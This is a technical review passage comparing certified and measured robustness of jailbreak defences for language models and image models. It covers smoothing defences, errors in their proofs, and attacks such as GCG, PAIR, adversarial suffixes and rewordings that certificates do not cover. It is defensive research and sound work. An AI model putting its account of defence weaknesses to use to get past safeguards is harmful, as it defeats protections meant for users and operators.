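The certificate requires an assumption about the suffix. A suffix is $k$-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least $k$ of its characters change, and works whenever fewer change. Let $a$ be the probability that a random copy changes at least $k$ suffix characters. The defence then succeeds with probability

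$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}a^t(1-a)^{N-t}.$$

The average attacked prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. With ten copies and 10% of characters changed, the formula gives these results:

| Changes needed to stop the attack ($k$) | Chance that one copy stops it | Chance that the defence succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.1% | over 99.99% |
| 8 | 78% | 99% |
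| 10 | 39% | 34% |
| 12 | 9% | 0.1% |

These rows share the same model and defence and differ only in the suffix, which the attacker chooses. The certificate therefore covers only attack strings that are fragile enough, and it does not cover an attacker who searches for a suffix that tolerates a dozen typos.

Taken literally, the assumption is also almost certainly false. It requires every string of the same length that differs from the suffix in at least $k$ places to fail. If an attacker can find two working suffixes of equal length that differ in at least $k$ places, neither is $k$-unstable. This hardly affects the calculation, because random typos practically never turn one working suffix into another, but the definition still needs an exception for rare cases.

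*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes the original assumption by allowing a small share $\varepsilon$ of the copies with at least $k$ changes to remain successful jailbreaks. With $k=8$ and $\varepsilon=10\%$ in the example above, the chance that one copy stops the attack is still at least 70%, and the defence succeeds at least 95% of the time. The relaxed assumption is more believable, but evaluators have to estimate $k$ and $\varepsilon$ from attacks they already have. A new attack can have different values, so the result is closer to an attack-specific evaluation than to a certificate.

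*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general and proposes one that works on closed-source models. The strength of any such guarantee depends on whether it covers every prompt in a stated set or only attacks with an assumed property.

SmoothLLM worked well in tests against the attacks it was designed for. With more than six copies of the prompt and random character swaps, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both models. Even two copies reduced it from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna. An adaptive version of GCG did no better, but Robey and colleagues optimized its prompts against a differentiable stand-in for the defence and then transferred them to SmoothLLM.

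SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR. It only halved the attack's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29. PAIR's reworded requests usually stay readable with a few typos, so there may be no small $k$ at which such an attack fails.

The defence typically needs at most 20 runs of the model per prompt, but the typos it adds also affect ordinary users. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% when the defence used 20 copies of each prompt with 5% of the characters changed. Heavier changes can raise the measured attack success rate, because the model may reply that the question is a string of unrelated words, and some judges count that reply as a jailbreak.

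Robey and colleagues suggest a variant that recovers the lost accuracy. It raises the threshold $\gamma$ to $(N-1)/N$ and answers the original prompt unless the vote signals a jailbreak. The description seems to contain a mistake, because with that threshold the vote signals a jailbreak only if all $N$ answers are jailbreaks. If an attack failed on even one copy, the model would answer the original prompt, on which the attack works. They report that the variant was about as robust as the original defense, so their code probably differs from the description.

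### Replacing words with synonyms

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, certify the label that a language model gives a text, such as positive or negative sentiment, against an attacker who replaces words. The method has four steps:

1. A language model shortens the text to its most informative words.
2. A program makes 1,000 copies, each with randomly chosen words replaced by synonyms.
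3. A clustering algorithm groups the copies by meaning and keeps the largest group.
4. The model labels the remaining copies, and the most common label wins.

If each copy keeps $s$ of the $n$ words and the attacker changes $d$, the probability that a copy keeps at least one changed word is

$$\Delta_d=1-\binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}.$$

CluCERT certifies the winning label $c$ against $d$ changes if $p_c-p_j>2\gamma\Delta_d$ for every other label $j$. The term $p_c$ is a lower confidence limit on the share of $c$, and $p_j$ is an upper confidence limit on the share of $j$. The factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to SmoothLLM's threshold.

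With $\gamma=1$, this is a known bound for copies in which masks hide all the other words. Wang and colleagues describe $\gamma$ as the stability of the step that fills in synonyms, and a smaller value makes it easier to certify a text. But a model could change its label whenever its input contains one of the attacker's words, which would move the shares by the full $\Delta_d$. A value below 1 is therefore an assumption about the model.

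Synonyms also weaken the proof because they depend on the word they replace, whereas a mask hides it completely. In the paper's example, an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite" in a sentence about an airline. When the program replaces that word, it looks up synonyms of "polite", so the attacker's choice affects even the copies that no longer contain "polite". Accounting for this would require a larger bound, but $\gamma$ can only make the bound smaller.

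The clustering step also departs from the proof because it discards copies after comparing them with each other, so the remaining copies are no longer independent draws from the distribution that $\Delta_d$ describes. Wang and colleagues prove that clustering enlarges the radius if it raises the winning label's share, but not that it would raise that share for every text an attacker could write.

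Even a correct radius would be measured in changes to the shortened text, but an attacker changes the original. Adding one word to the original could alter which words the language model rates as informative, and the shortened text might then differ in several places.

On GPT-3.5, CluCERT's average reported radius was 1.58 words for short movie reviews, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for maths problems. RanMASK, an earlier masking method, averaged 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. These radii are better read as estimates than as certificates. CluCERT took about a seventh as long as a method that uses a language model to fill in the masked words. In separate tests on Vicuna, two automated text attacks had success rates of 27% to 41% against CluCERT and 43% to 52% against RanMASK.

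### Hiding tokens to certify refusals

CluCERT's certified results concern labels and maths answers. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to whether a model refuses or complies. Their method, Certified Semantic Smoothing, makes many copies of the prompt, each showing the model the full system message and formatting but only a random selection of the user's tokens, and takes a majority vote. They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to recognize harmful requests from partial text.

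Suppose the user's part of the prompt has $N$ tokens, each copy keeps $k$ of them, and the attacker replaces $R$. The probability that a copy contains none of the replaced tokens is

$$\rho=\binom{N-R}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

The paper's theorem certifies the majority outcome if its share exceeds the other outcome's by more than $1-2\rho$. However, the proof derives a required lead of more than $2-2\rho$ and presents this as the same inequality.

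A simple example shows that the theorem is wrong and the proof's condition is right. Suppose each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, and the model refuses every copy of the original prompt, so the lead is 1. The attacker replaces one token with a trigger that makes the model comply whenever the trigger is visible. It is visible in 70% of the copies, so the model now complies with the majority of them. The theorem would have certified this prompt because it requires a lead of only 0.4, whereas the proof requires 1.4, which no model can reach.

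The difference is large enough to invalidate most of the reported radii. The two right-hand columns below give the largest radius each condition allows if all 100,000 copies agree, at the paper's 99.9% confidence level. These limits are for a very long prompt, and a shorter one can only lower them.

| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Limit under the theorem | Limit under its proof |
|---|---|---|---|
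| 10% | 28 | 90 | 6 |
| 30% | 21 | 26 | 1 |
| 50% | 15 | 13 | 0 |
| 70% | 8 | 7 | 0 |

At 50% and 70%, the reported radii exceed what even the incorrect theorem allows, so the theorem's error can't be the only problem. Another table in the paper gives an average radius of 14.6 for the 70% setting, which Cheng and colleagues recommend. Keeping only 10% of the tokens would allow a valid radius of up to 6, but the model then scored 34% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 68% in the recommended setting.

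Cheng and colleagues also claim a "deterministic certificate", but their algorithm estimates the shares from random copies. Even with the correct condition, each certificate would have up to a 0.1% chance of being unjustified. A deterministic version would have to run every possible selection of tokens, about 5.6 billion for a 40-token prompt with 28 tokens kept, and they acknowledge that this is infeasible.

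The error in the theorem doesn't invalidate the reported fall in GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%, because that result comes from running attacks. The success rates of TAP and AutoDAN also fell, from 68.9% to 0.8% and from 72.1% to 1.5% respectively. All three are existing attacks that weren't designed to break this defence. The baseline is the original Llama-3-8B, before fine-tuning, so some of the improvement may come from training the model to refuse harmful requests rather than from the vote.

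Other claims in the paper need caution too. It reports 1.95 seconds per answer, compared with 0.85 for the undefended model. That time can hardly include 100,000 runs, so the timed system presumably used far fewer copies than the certified one. The paper also lists erase-and-check as a heuristic with no certificate, although erase-and-check has a valid proof. It gives SmoothLLM a certified radius in tokens, which SmoothLLM's own theory doesn't provide.

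### Noise on the image

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, avoid the difficulties of altering text by adding Gaussian noise only to the image that accompanies a prompt. The model answers each noisy copy, and a second language model labels the answers harmful or harmless. The steps from image to label form an ordinary two-class classifier, so the Gaussian radius applies without a new proof. For that exact prompt, no change to the image with an L2 norm below the radius can alter the majority label.

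The same approach works for a robot that chooses from a fixed list of commands, with each command as a class. For free text, the judge can group answers that mean the same thing and count the votes for each group.

A certificate of this kind applies to the majority vote, not any single answer. If 80% of the answers are harmless, the vote returns "harmless", but a randomly chosen answer still has a 20% chance of being harmful. Seferis and colleagues note that in the harmful-or-harmless version, the smoothed system produces a different type of output from the original model.

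They also consider errors by the judge. Suppose the judge reverses each verdict with the same probability $\epsilon<1/2$, and labels a share $q$ of the answers as harmless. The true share is then

$$p=\frac{q-\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

If $q$ is above one half, $p$ is at least as large as $q$, so the radius computed without correcting for the judge's errors is smaller than necessary but still safe. For example, if $q=0.90$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, $p$ is about 0.94.

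This depends on the judge making both kinds of error equally often. Suppose it misses 20% of harmful answers but never flags a harmless one. If 45% of the answers are harmless, the judge labels 56% as harmless, and the procedure can certify a verdict of harmless even though most of the answers are harmful.

Seferis and colleagues' main practical aim is to reduce computation. They say that two to three orders of magnitude fewer samples are enough "with minimal loss". Their approximation for the average radius with $n$ copies, relative to a larger number $N$, is

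$$\frac{R_n}{R_N}\approx\frac{1-1.64\,z/\sqrt{n}}{1-1.64\,z/\sqrt{N}}.$$

At 99.9% confidence, $z$ is about 3.29, so going from 10,000 copies to 100 should leave 49% of the radius. Experiments on LLaVA 1.6, an open-weight vision-language model, matched this estimate, with about half the radius remaining and about 15% of the certified accuracy lost. The method saves computation by accepting a considerably smaller certificate, which is reasonable when the alternative is no certificate at all.

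Because the noisy copies don't depend on each other, a server can process them in parallel. On four A100 graphics cards, up to 50 copies took about 1.6 seconds, 100 took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds.

The certified radii are small compared with the image changes used in known attacks on such models. With the noise level of 0.5 used in the experiments, 10,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most 1.60, while the image attack used to test Retention Score allowed an L2 change of about 24. Some prompts get no certificate of refusal because the model mostly complies with them when the image is noisy. This happened with one of the four prompts whose results the paper plots.

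The table compares what the five methods certify with what their experiments found.

| Method | What the certificate concerns | Permitted changes | Condition or gap | Model runs per input | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check, Kumar and colleagues | Detector's label for a prompt | Up to $d$ added tokens | Detector must flag the clean request | $d+1$ for suffixes, up to about $nd$ for one block anywhere in $n$ tokens | 92% or 100% of harmful test prompts certified |
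| SmoothLLM, Robey and colleagues | Whether the returned answer is a jailbreak | None beyond the given attack suffix | Suffix must fail once $k$ characters change | Usually up to 20 | GCG success below 1%, measured |
| CluCERT, Wang and colleagues | Model's label for a text | Replaced words in the shortened text | Proof doesn't cover synonyms or clustering | 1,000 | Average radius of 1.16 to 3.51 words |
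| Certified Semantic Smoothing, Cheng and colleagues | Refusal or compliance | Replaced tokens in the user's text | Theorem contradicts its proof | 100,000 | Median radius of 8 tokens claimed, 0 supported; GCG success 1.2%, measured |
| Image smoothing, Seferis and colleagues | Judge's majority verdict on the answers | L2 changes to the image, with fixed text | Judge must err equally in both directions for the verdict to describe the answers | 100 to 10,000 | 100 runs give about half the radius of 10,000 |

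## Why certified and measured robustness differ

Chen and colleagues both attacked a family of randomized defences and computed certificates for it, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Even when the attack could add 20 tokens to a prompt, it failed on at least 80% of prompts. The certificates covered about two changed tokens, or a suffix of about six. Some of this difference is a real gap between the failures that attacks find and those that proofs rule out. The rest comes from comparing different systems, from the number of samples, and from edits that change what a request means.

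### The same defence from both sides

The defence, DiffTextPure, randomly masks or replaces some of the prompt's tokens. A second model repairs the damaged text, and the protected model answers the repaired version. The repair model usually restores ordinary wording but can't reconstruct a garbled attack suffix. It sometimes also changes the request. In one example, it changed "hack into" a corporate network to "log into", and the protected model answered the changed request.

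In the attack experiment, the attacker had white-box access to the model and the defence. Chen and colleagues used 50 requests from AdvBench and altered 25% of tokens on average. They also attacked four deterministic defences: a filter for improbable text, example refusals in the prompt, a reminder to behave responsibly, and a form of adversarial training. The first three rows below show how often the attack failed. The last two rows give the average number of changed tokens that the certificates cover, with 10% of tokens altered.

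| | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack failed, deterministic defences | 0% | 0% to 2% | 0% |
| Attack failed, random masking | 86% | 88% | 80% |
| Attack failed, random replacement | 82% | 86% | 82% |
| Certified tokens, random masking | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.82 |
| Certified tokens, random replacement | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.54 |

The 2% is one prompt out of 50. With that sample size, a result of 82% is compatible with a true rate between about 69% and 91%, so the table can't be used to rank the two random kernels.

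The best certified radius for changed tokens was 2.02, with a detector built on GPT-4o. For added suffixes, the radius was 6.41 with random replacement and 6.57 with masking, both with a detector built on Llama-3-8B. The abstract puts 2.02 and 6.41 side by side, so a reader could easily assume they came from the same detector.

SmoothLLM needs separate treatment because it alters characters, so a radius for it would count characters, and three changed characters may amount to only one changed word. Chen and colleagues report that masking did 30% better than SmoothLLM under their attack, but they warn against concluding that masking is more robust, because they think it probably just adds more randomness, which disrupts the attack.

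### Two different systems

The percentages come from the attack experiment, which judged a language model's answers to prompts that had been altered and repaired. The certified radii apply to a safety detector's average verdict over all random alterations of a prompt. A detector can flag a prompt that the language model would have refused anyway, and it can miss one that the language model would answer.

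The certified detector also uses a very low threshold, 0.000046, which appears only in the appendix. It blocks a prompt if more than about one in 22,000 altered copies looks harmful. Chen and colleagues chose this value because the detector raised no false alarms on 100,000 altered copies of ordinary requests, which puts the false alarm rate below 0.000046 at 99% confidence.

They report that adding the suffix "do not answer this question" makes the detector classify "how to make a bomb" as safe. That suffix is about five tokens long, within the average certified length of 6.57, but the two results conflict only if they refer to the same decision rule. With 25% masking, all five added tokens disappear from about one copy in 1,000, and the detector then receives only the bomb request. One flagged copy in 1,000 is far above the threshold, so the certified rule would block the prompt even if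 nearly every individual run classified it as safe.

Chen and colleagues say that developers are responsible for certification and that users then need only a constant number of runs. But a very low threshold requires many runs per prompt. If an attacker reduces the share of flagged copies to one in 1,000, a service that runs the detector once will miss the attack 99.9% of the time.

To measure how much of the gap comes from this mismatch, an evaluator could attack the certified rule itself, with its threshold and its full number of copies. If attacks began to succeed with suffixes of seven or eight tokens, the certificate would be close to the rule's true robustness, and the success rates for the language model's answers would be a poor comparison. If attacks still failed at 20 tokens, either the certificate would understate the rule's robustness or the attack would be too weak.

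### Attacks that miss existing failures

Tests of the deterministic defences show that a weak attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues used the same search, but the attacker knew only the underlying model and not the defence. The attack failed on 70% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the defence. When the attacker also knew the defence, the attack succeeded on nearly all of them. The models and defences were the same in both cases, so the high robustness scores in the first case were due to the attacker not knowing the defence.

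The researchers attribute the failure of earlier white-box attacks to a software inconsistency in the earlier evaluations, and say that their own improvements to the search mostly saved time. A defence that had looked robust for months could therefore have owed its score to a bug in the evaluation code.

They still see value in the simpler defences, because many real attackers don't know the defence and prompts that work in one setting often fail in another. They say that a changed prompt and a simple detector may be the most effective practical protection. But a defence's 70% to 100% success rate against an uninformed attacker is not evidence about the worst case.

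The randomized defences' high scores are probably also partly due to the attack's weakness. The search didn't settle on a solution within 1,000 steps, because the same suffix can succeed under one random alteration and fail under the next. Chen and colleagues state that their attack is ineffective against this kind of defence. The 80% to 88% is still a valid upper bound on worst-case robustness for those prompts and that budget, but the bound may be very loose.

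They go further and say that a well-chosen suffix could reduce the 82% to 0%. Their one example doesn't establish this, because the suffix that fools the detector also tells the language model not to answer, so an attacker gets no harmful instructions. The 82% counts harmful answers, and lowering it would take a suffix that gets past the randomness and still makes the model comply.

Adaptive attacks that account for the randomness, run with steadily larger budgets, would give better evidence. If their failure rate kept falling as the budget grew, weak attacks would explain much of the gap. A plateau across several unrelated attacks, including human ones, would suggest that the proof is loose. A plateau in one attack isn't enough, because that attack may be stuck.

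### The radius that sampling allows

For suffixes, the number of samples explains nearly all of the certified radius. In the suffix experiments, the defence leaves the opening tokens of the prompt unchanged and alters only the rest, including the padding that stands in for a suffix, so the harmful request can stay visible in every copy. This is why the suffix radii are so much larger than the radii for changes anywhere in the prompt.

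Under the masking formula, even a detector that flags every copy of the original prompt can't have a radius larger than

$$d_{\max}=\left\lfloor\frac{\log\tau}{\log\beta}\right\rfloor,$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold and $\beta$ the probability of masking a token. With $\tau=0.000046$, the limits and the reported averages are:

| Probability of masking a token | Largest possible radius | Reported average suffix radius |
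|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 3.87 |
| 25% | 7 | 6.57 |
| 50% | 14 | 12.35 |

Most prompts must be at or near the limit. A better detector could add less than half a token to the average in the first two rows. The 6.57 therefore comes mainly from the masking probability and the threshold, and is weak evidence of how hard the detector is to attack.

(The appendix gives a threshold of 0.00046 for 25% masking, ten times the value used here. That must be a mistake, because it would limit the radius to five tokens. The smaller threshold fits all the reported averages.)

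The threshold is low only because Chen and colleagues used 100,000 copies to check for false alarms and a million to certify each prompt. Each token added to the radius multiplies the number of copies needed by about $1/\beta$, which is four with 25% masking and ten with 10%. Certifying the attack's full budget of 20 tokens would take about ten trillion copies per prompt with 25% masking and about ten million with 50%. In both cases, the detector would have to flag every copy of the harmful prompt and no copy of the harmless ones.

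If sampling is the main limit, more copies should increase the radius in these steps. If the radius stops growing, the detector's mistakes have become the limit. Chen and colleagues say that, with 10% masking and 100,000 copies, more than one mistake cuts the radius from 4 to at most 1. By their formula, the decline should be more gradual. The radius should fall only to 3, and a radius of 1 would require the detector to miss close to 1% of copies.

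These limits also make the size of the gap depend on the budget. With 25% masking, no radius can exceed 7 and the average is 6.57, so at least 86% of the prompts must have a certificate for suffixes of up to five tokens. None has one for 20 tokens. An evaluator could therefore report a strong guarantee or none for the same detector, depending on the suffix length they chose.

A larger masking probability can lengthen the radius. At 100%, the detector ignores everything after the opening tokens, so no suffix can affect it and the radius is unlimited. But this means it also ignores a suffix that makes the request harmless. Chen and colleagues note that full masking resembles erase-and-check with an unlimited number of deletions.

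### Proofs that assume the worst detector

The masking proof uses only the detector's average score on the original prompt, so it must allow for a detector that labels a prompt harmless whenever even one of the attacker's tokens is left unmasked.

Real detectors are unlikely to behave like that. The effect of the earlier suffix, "do not answer this question", depends mostly on the word "not", which the defence masks in a quarter of the copies. A reasonable detector would probably flag many of those copies, unless the repair model put the word back. Its score might then be closer to 25% than to the 0.1% that the proof guarantees.

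An evaluator could test this by measuring the detector's average score on the most damaging prompts that attackers can find. If strong attacks with five added tokens never pushed the score below 25%, that would only suggest that the proof is very loose for that detector, because the attacks might have missed the worst suffix. If an attack pushed the score to 0.2%, the proof could hardly be improved.

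An exhaustive test is possible when an attack changes only one token. A 12-token request and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens give about 384,000 one-token replacements, few enough to run through a small detector. Two replacements give about 68 billion combinations, so exhaustive testing can't replace a certificate for attacks that change more tokens. For one-token changes, it could still show how often a detector is safe where the certificate offers no guarantee.

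A tighter proof has to use more information, and measuring that information takes samples too. An earlier masking method added a second measured quantity to improve the bound. Chen and colleagues argue that the bound left out the sampling error in that quantity, and that the advantage disappears once that error is included.

A poor repair model can also lower the certified radius, which can look like a weakness of the proof. With the same detector and 10% masking, the average radius for changed tokens was 1.82 when a language diffusion model did the repairs, 2.76 with GPT-4o, and 0 with Vicuna or Llama-3. Neither of these small models followed the repair instructions. Llama-3 often replied "(no output)", and Vicuna repeated its instructions. The detector therefore received useless text, so a radius of 0 here doesn't show that an attack exists.

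Random replacement was harder for GPT-4o than masking because no mask marked the damaged words. GPT-4o often changed too many words and replaced harmful words with harmless ones. The average suffix radius fell to 1.28, compared with 6.41 for the diffusion model. Random replacement has a slightly better theoretical bound, but this does not help if the repair model lowers the score.

### The ceiling set by meaning

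No attack or proof can remove the part of the gap that comes from edits that change what a request asks for. A single edit can make a harmful request harmless, as the change from "bomb" to "cake" showed, and a correct detector should then change its verdict.

Chen and colleagues define $K(x)$ as the smallest number of words whose replacement makes a harmful request $x$ harmless. A correct detector's certified radius $R(x)$ then satisfies

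$$R(x)\le K(x)-1.$$

For the bomb request, $K$ is 1 and the ceiling is 0. Across AdvBench, the average ceiling is 2.12 changed words. The paper calls this ceiling the human bound in one part and the trivial bound in another. It comes from counting keywords, so it doesn't measure how well people detect harmful requests.

The best radius in the main experiment, 2.02, is 95% of that ceiling, so on short requests like these, meaning limits the certificate and better proofs could add very little. This holds only at the very low threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, neither 10% nor 25% masking could certify even one changed token.

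A higher masking probability doesn't help against edits anywhere in the prompt, because it hides the keywords from the detector. With Llama-3-8B, the average radius fell from 1.82 at 10% masking to 1.44 at 25%, and to 0 at the highest level tested. The defence masks all of a request's keywords with probability $\beta^{K(x)}$, and no detector can then tell whether the request was harmful, so a correct detector's average score can't exceed $1-\beta^{K(x)}$. The paper uses this limit to calculate a second ceiling, which it calls the Bayesian bound.

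To see what happens with longer prompts, Chen and colleagues repeated each request several times and certified the result with Llama-3-8B:

| Copies of the request in the prompt | Keyword ceiling | Bayesian bound | Best certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.10 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 5.24 | 4.54 | 4.20 |
| 3 | 8.36 | 6.16 | 5.90 |
| 5 | 14.6 | 7.96 | 6.84 |

With five copies, the certificate covers less than half of what the keyword ceiling allows. The researchers conclude that longer prompts may need a new certification method. But the threshold is a large part of the problem. The 6.84 comes from 25% masking, where the limit is 7. With a threshold close enough to zero, masking could in principle reach the keyword ceiling. But for a prompt with 15 keywords, the guaranteed score after 14 changes would be about three in a billion, which is positive but far too small to measure. A less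 pessimistic proof would help because the guaranteed score would shrink more slowly.

Repeating a request is also an artificial way to lengthen a prompt, because every copy adds keywords. Changing one word may be enough to make a 500-word story that ends with "how to make a bomb" harmless. In that case, its ceiling would be 0 regardless of its length.

The keyword count isn't exact either. With GPT-4o as the repair model, the radius is 2.76, above the average ceiling of 2.12. Chen and colleagues explain that the ceiling includes edits that leave a sentence ungrammatical, and that GPT-4o uses grammar to restore the original wording. Whether such edits make a request harmless can't be determined mathematically, so someone has to judge. If they do, the certified detector will block some harmless prompts, and if they don't, the ceiling was too low.

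Chen and colleagues point out that adding the suffix "Do not answer this", which they count as four tokens, makes the bomb request harmless. A correct detector should then stop flagging it, so its suffix radius for this request is at most 3, well below the average of 6.57. A cautious operator may be happy to block such prompts anyway. The longer radius is then useful, but it describes a strict policy and no longer measures how well the detector recognizes harm.

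Attack success rates don't have this ceiling. If an attacker turns a bomb request into a cake request, the evaluator doesn't count the recipe as a jailbreak. A perfect model could therefore resist every attack at any budget and still have a certified radius of 0 on the bomb request. To remove this difference, a certificate would have to cover only the edits that leave a request harmful, and no one has a formula for that set.

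### How images compare

Meaning is much less of an obstacle for images, because a small change to the pixel values doesn't change what the image shows. The mathematics of the noise is also more favourable. With noise of standard deviation 1, the distributions of noisy copies of an image and of a version changed by an L2 distance of 0.5 overlap by about 80%. With 10% masking, the distributions for two prompts that differ in three tokens overlap by only 0.1%. (The paper prints 0.01%, but $0.1^3$ is 0.001.) A smoothed image classifier with 60% of the votes for one class still has a certified radius of about a quarter of the noise's standard deviation, while a text detector with a score of 90% can't certify a single changed token at 10% masking.

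*VanillaBench*, which measures robustness with attacks, lists a best robust accuracy of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. That model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the 20 models on the leaderboard average 76.36%, and on ImageNet at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, 30 models average 46.69%.

Certified results often use other perturbation budgets. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracies of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at 1.5, which are 5.2 and 2.1 points above the best methods it was compared with. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) claims higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the methods in a 2023 benchmark, at radii of 0.25, 0.5 and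 1.0. On ImageNet, methods that use diffusion models had higher certified accuracy, but its method was 9 to 12 times faster.

If the radius of 0.75 is an L2 distance, the certified result can be roughly compared with the leaderboard. Certified accuracy cannot fall as the radius shrinks, so the same model must have at least 44.3% at 0.5. The leaderboard average at 0.5 is 32 points higher, and Rebuffi_extra, the strongest model in the GREAT Score comparison, is 38 points higher at 82.32%. But these figures come from different models, and the certified result calls for some caution because the paper also reports a certified accuracy of 8.52% at a radius of 2 with noise of only 0.25. The ordinary Gaussian formula would require about $10^{16}$ noisy copies to certify that radius, so the guarantee must depend on something besides the noise.

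The L-infinity figures are even harder to match with L2 certificates. Changing every value of an ImageNet photograph by 4/255 gives an L2 distance of about 6.1, twice the largest radius that smoothing usually certifies. For CIFAR-10, changing every value by 8/255 gives about 1.7. An L2 certificate of that size would cover the whole L-infinity budget, but also many concentrated changes that the L-infinity attacker can't make.

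Certified accuracy has therefore improved, but these results don't show whether the gap has narrowed. A gain of a few points over earlier certificates narrows the gap only if the best measured accuracy at the same distance and radius rose by less. Even then, the model with the highest certified accuracy and the model with the highest accuracy under attack are usually different networks, so the difference between their scores doesn't show how many images remain undecided for either one.

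*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses a better design because it reports certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for the same seven-layer network, on CIFAR-10 at L-infinity budgets of 2/255 and 8/255. At each budget, the difference between the two accuracies is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under attack but the verifier can't prove safe.

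Running an exact verifier for longer on those images would show whether the original proof was too weak or AutoAttack missed failing inputs. In the first case, the verifier would prove most of the images safe, and in the second it would find the inputs that AutoAttack missed. Scionis and colleagues also criticise AutoAttack for having no built-in way to tell a strong defence from a weak attack.

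## Attacks that certificates do not cover

A certificate that rules out "any attack" covers only attacks within its stated set of changes. For language models, most of what a real attacker would try lies outside that set.

Consider two requests to a cooking assistant:

- How do I make bread rise faster?
- Give me tips for speeding up dough fermentation.

The two requests ask for the same thing but share no words, and their punctuation differs. Turning one into the other means replacing seven words and adding an eighth. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, the best average radius was about two changed tokens. Their suffix certificates and erase-and-check allow more tokens, but only if they are added to an otherwise unchanged request.

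Simple rewordings can work as attacks. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues cite findings that changing a harmful request's tense or making it politer got past most leading models of the time. An evaluator could certify many wordings separately, but a ten-word request with three choices for each word has 59,049 possible wordings, even with the same sentence structure.

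Long conversations are even harder to certify. An attacker who sends ten 50-word messages writes 500 words, and the model's replies also become part of its input. A certificate covers changes to a given prompt, but here there is no original conversation to compare against. A detector certified on each message could still miss a request that the attacker has spread over several.

Certified changes to images are also small. At the noise level Seferis and colleagues used, 10,000 noisy copies can certify an L2 change of at most 1.60. That is less than the change from turning a single pixel from black to white ($\sqrt3\approx1.73$) or from brightening a whole 224 by 224 colour image by 1% of the full range (3.9). Schwinn and colleagues note that image defences that work well against small pixel changes can fail against simple colour changes, weather effects or a patch stuck on an object. Even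 within the certified set, a certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, not that it is true, so Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, advise caution in treating one as a sign that a label is correct.

### Why the image problem was easier

Defending against small pixel changes is a simplified problem, and researchers still haven't solved it. The best CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* misclassifies about a quarter of the images under attack. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the field has moved on to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate, and warn that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress.

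Attacks on language models are hard to define because researchers put few limits on the attacker. They usually allow any prompt, and some also let the attacker retrain the model or remove parts of it. There is little reason to study retraining or removal as an attack on an image classifier, because anyone who can retrain a classifier can easily make it inaccurate. But someone who wants one forbidden answer from a language model doesn't care about damage to its other abilities. With so few limits, some attacks succeed trivially, such as asking a model to repeat harmful text that the user supplied, which gives the user no new information.

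Rando and colleagues see little hope for principled defences without a formal goal and a bounded set of changes the attacker can make. They say that nobody can formally analyse or quantify the security of existing approaches, including detectors and random changes to the prompt. That goes too far for erase-and-check, which has a short and valid proof. But the proof works only because Kumar and colleagues bounded the attacker's changes, so it supports the broader argument.

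Companies sometimes update the models behind online services without announcing it, so a published attack success rate may describe a model that no longer exists. A certificate would have the same problem, since it applies to one version of a model with one set of settings.

Rando and colleagues mention the objection that jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler than image attacks, because a model only has to avoid certain behaviour whatever the context, whereas a classifier must still be able to give every label when it is correct. A model could avoid that behaviour by refusing every request. But if it must also answer harmless questions, someone has to decide where harm begins, which brings back much of the difficulty. Others argue that several imperfect defences together may be secure enough in practice.

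### Smaller problems with clearer answers

Schwinn and colleagues propose breaking the problem into measurable parts. They object that current benchmark scores mix a model's robustness with its developer's choices. HarmBench, for example, counts reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, but some developers never trained their models to avoid it. Such a model gets a worse score even if no attack changes its behaviour.

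One proposal is to test one narrow rule at a time, such as whether a model uses slurs when told to, because slurs are much easier to detect than harm in general. Another is to train a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger, then test whether an attack can obtain the key.

When a model has a hidden trigger, the evaluator knows that a successful input exists, unlike in ordinary attack-based testing. In a hypothetical test where an attack obtained the key from 30 of 100 such models, it would have missed at least 70 known weaknesses. The result wouldn't transfer directly to ordinary models, because a planted trigger may be easier or harder to find than a natural weakness.

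Image researchers could check a robustness test simply by removing the limit on how much an attack may change the picture. The attack should then always succeed, since it can replace the picture with another one, so a failure meant that something was wrong with the test. Schwinn and colleagues say this check doesn't carry over to language models, because even unlimited attacks often fail without considerable manual work.

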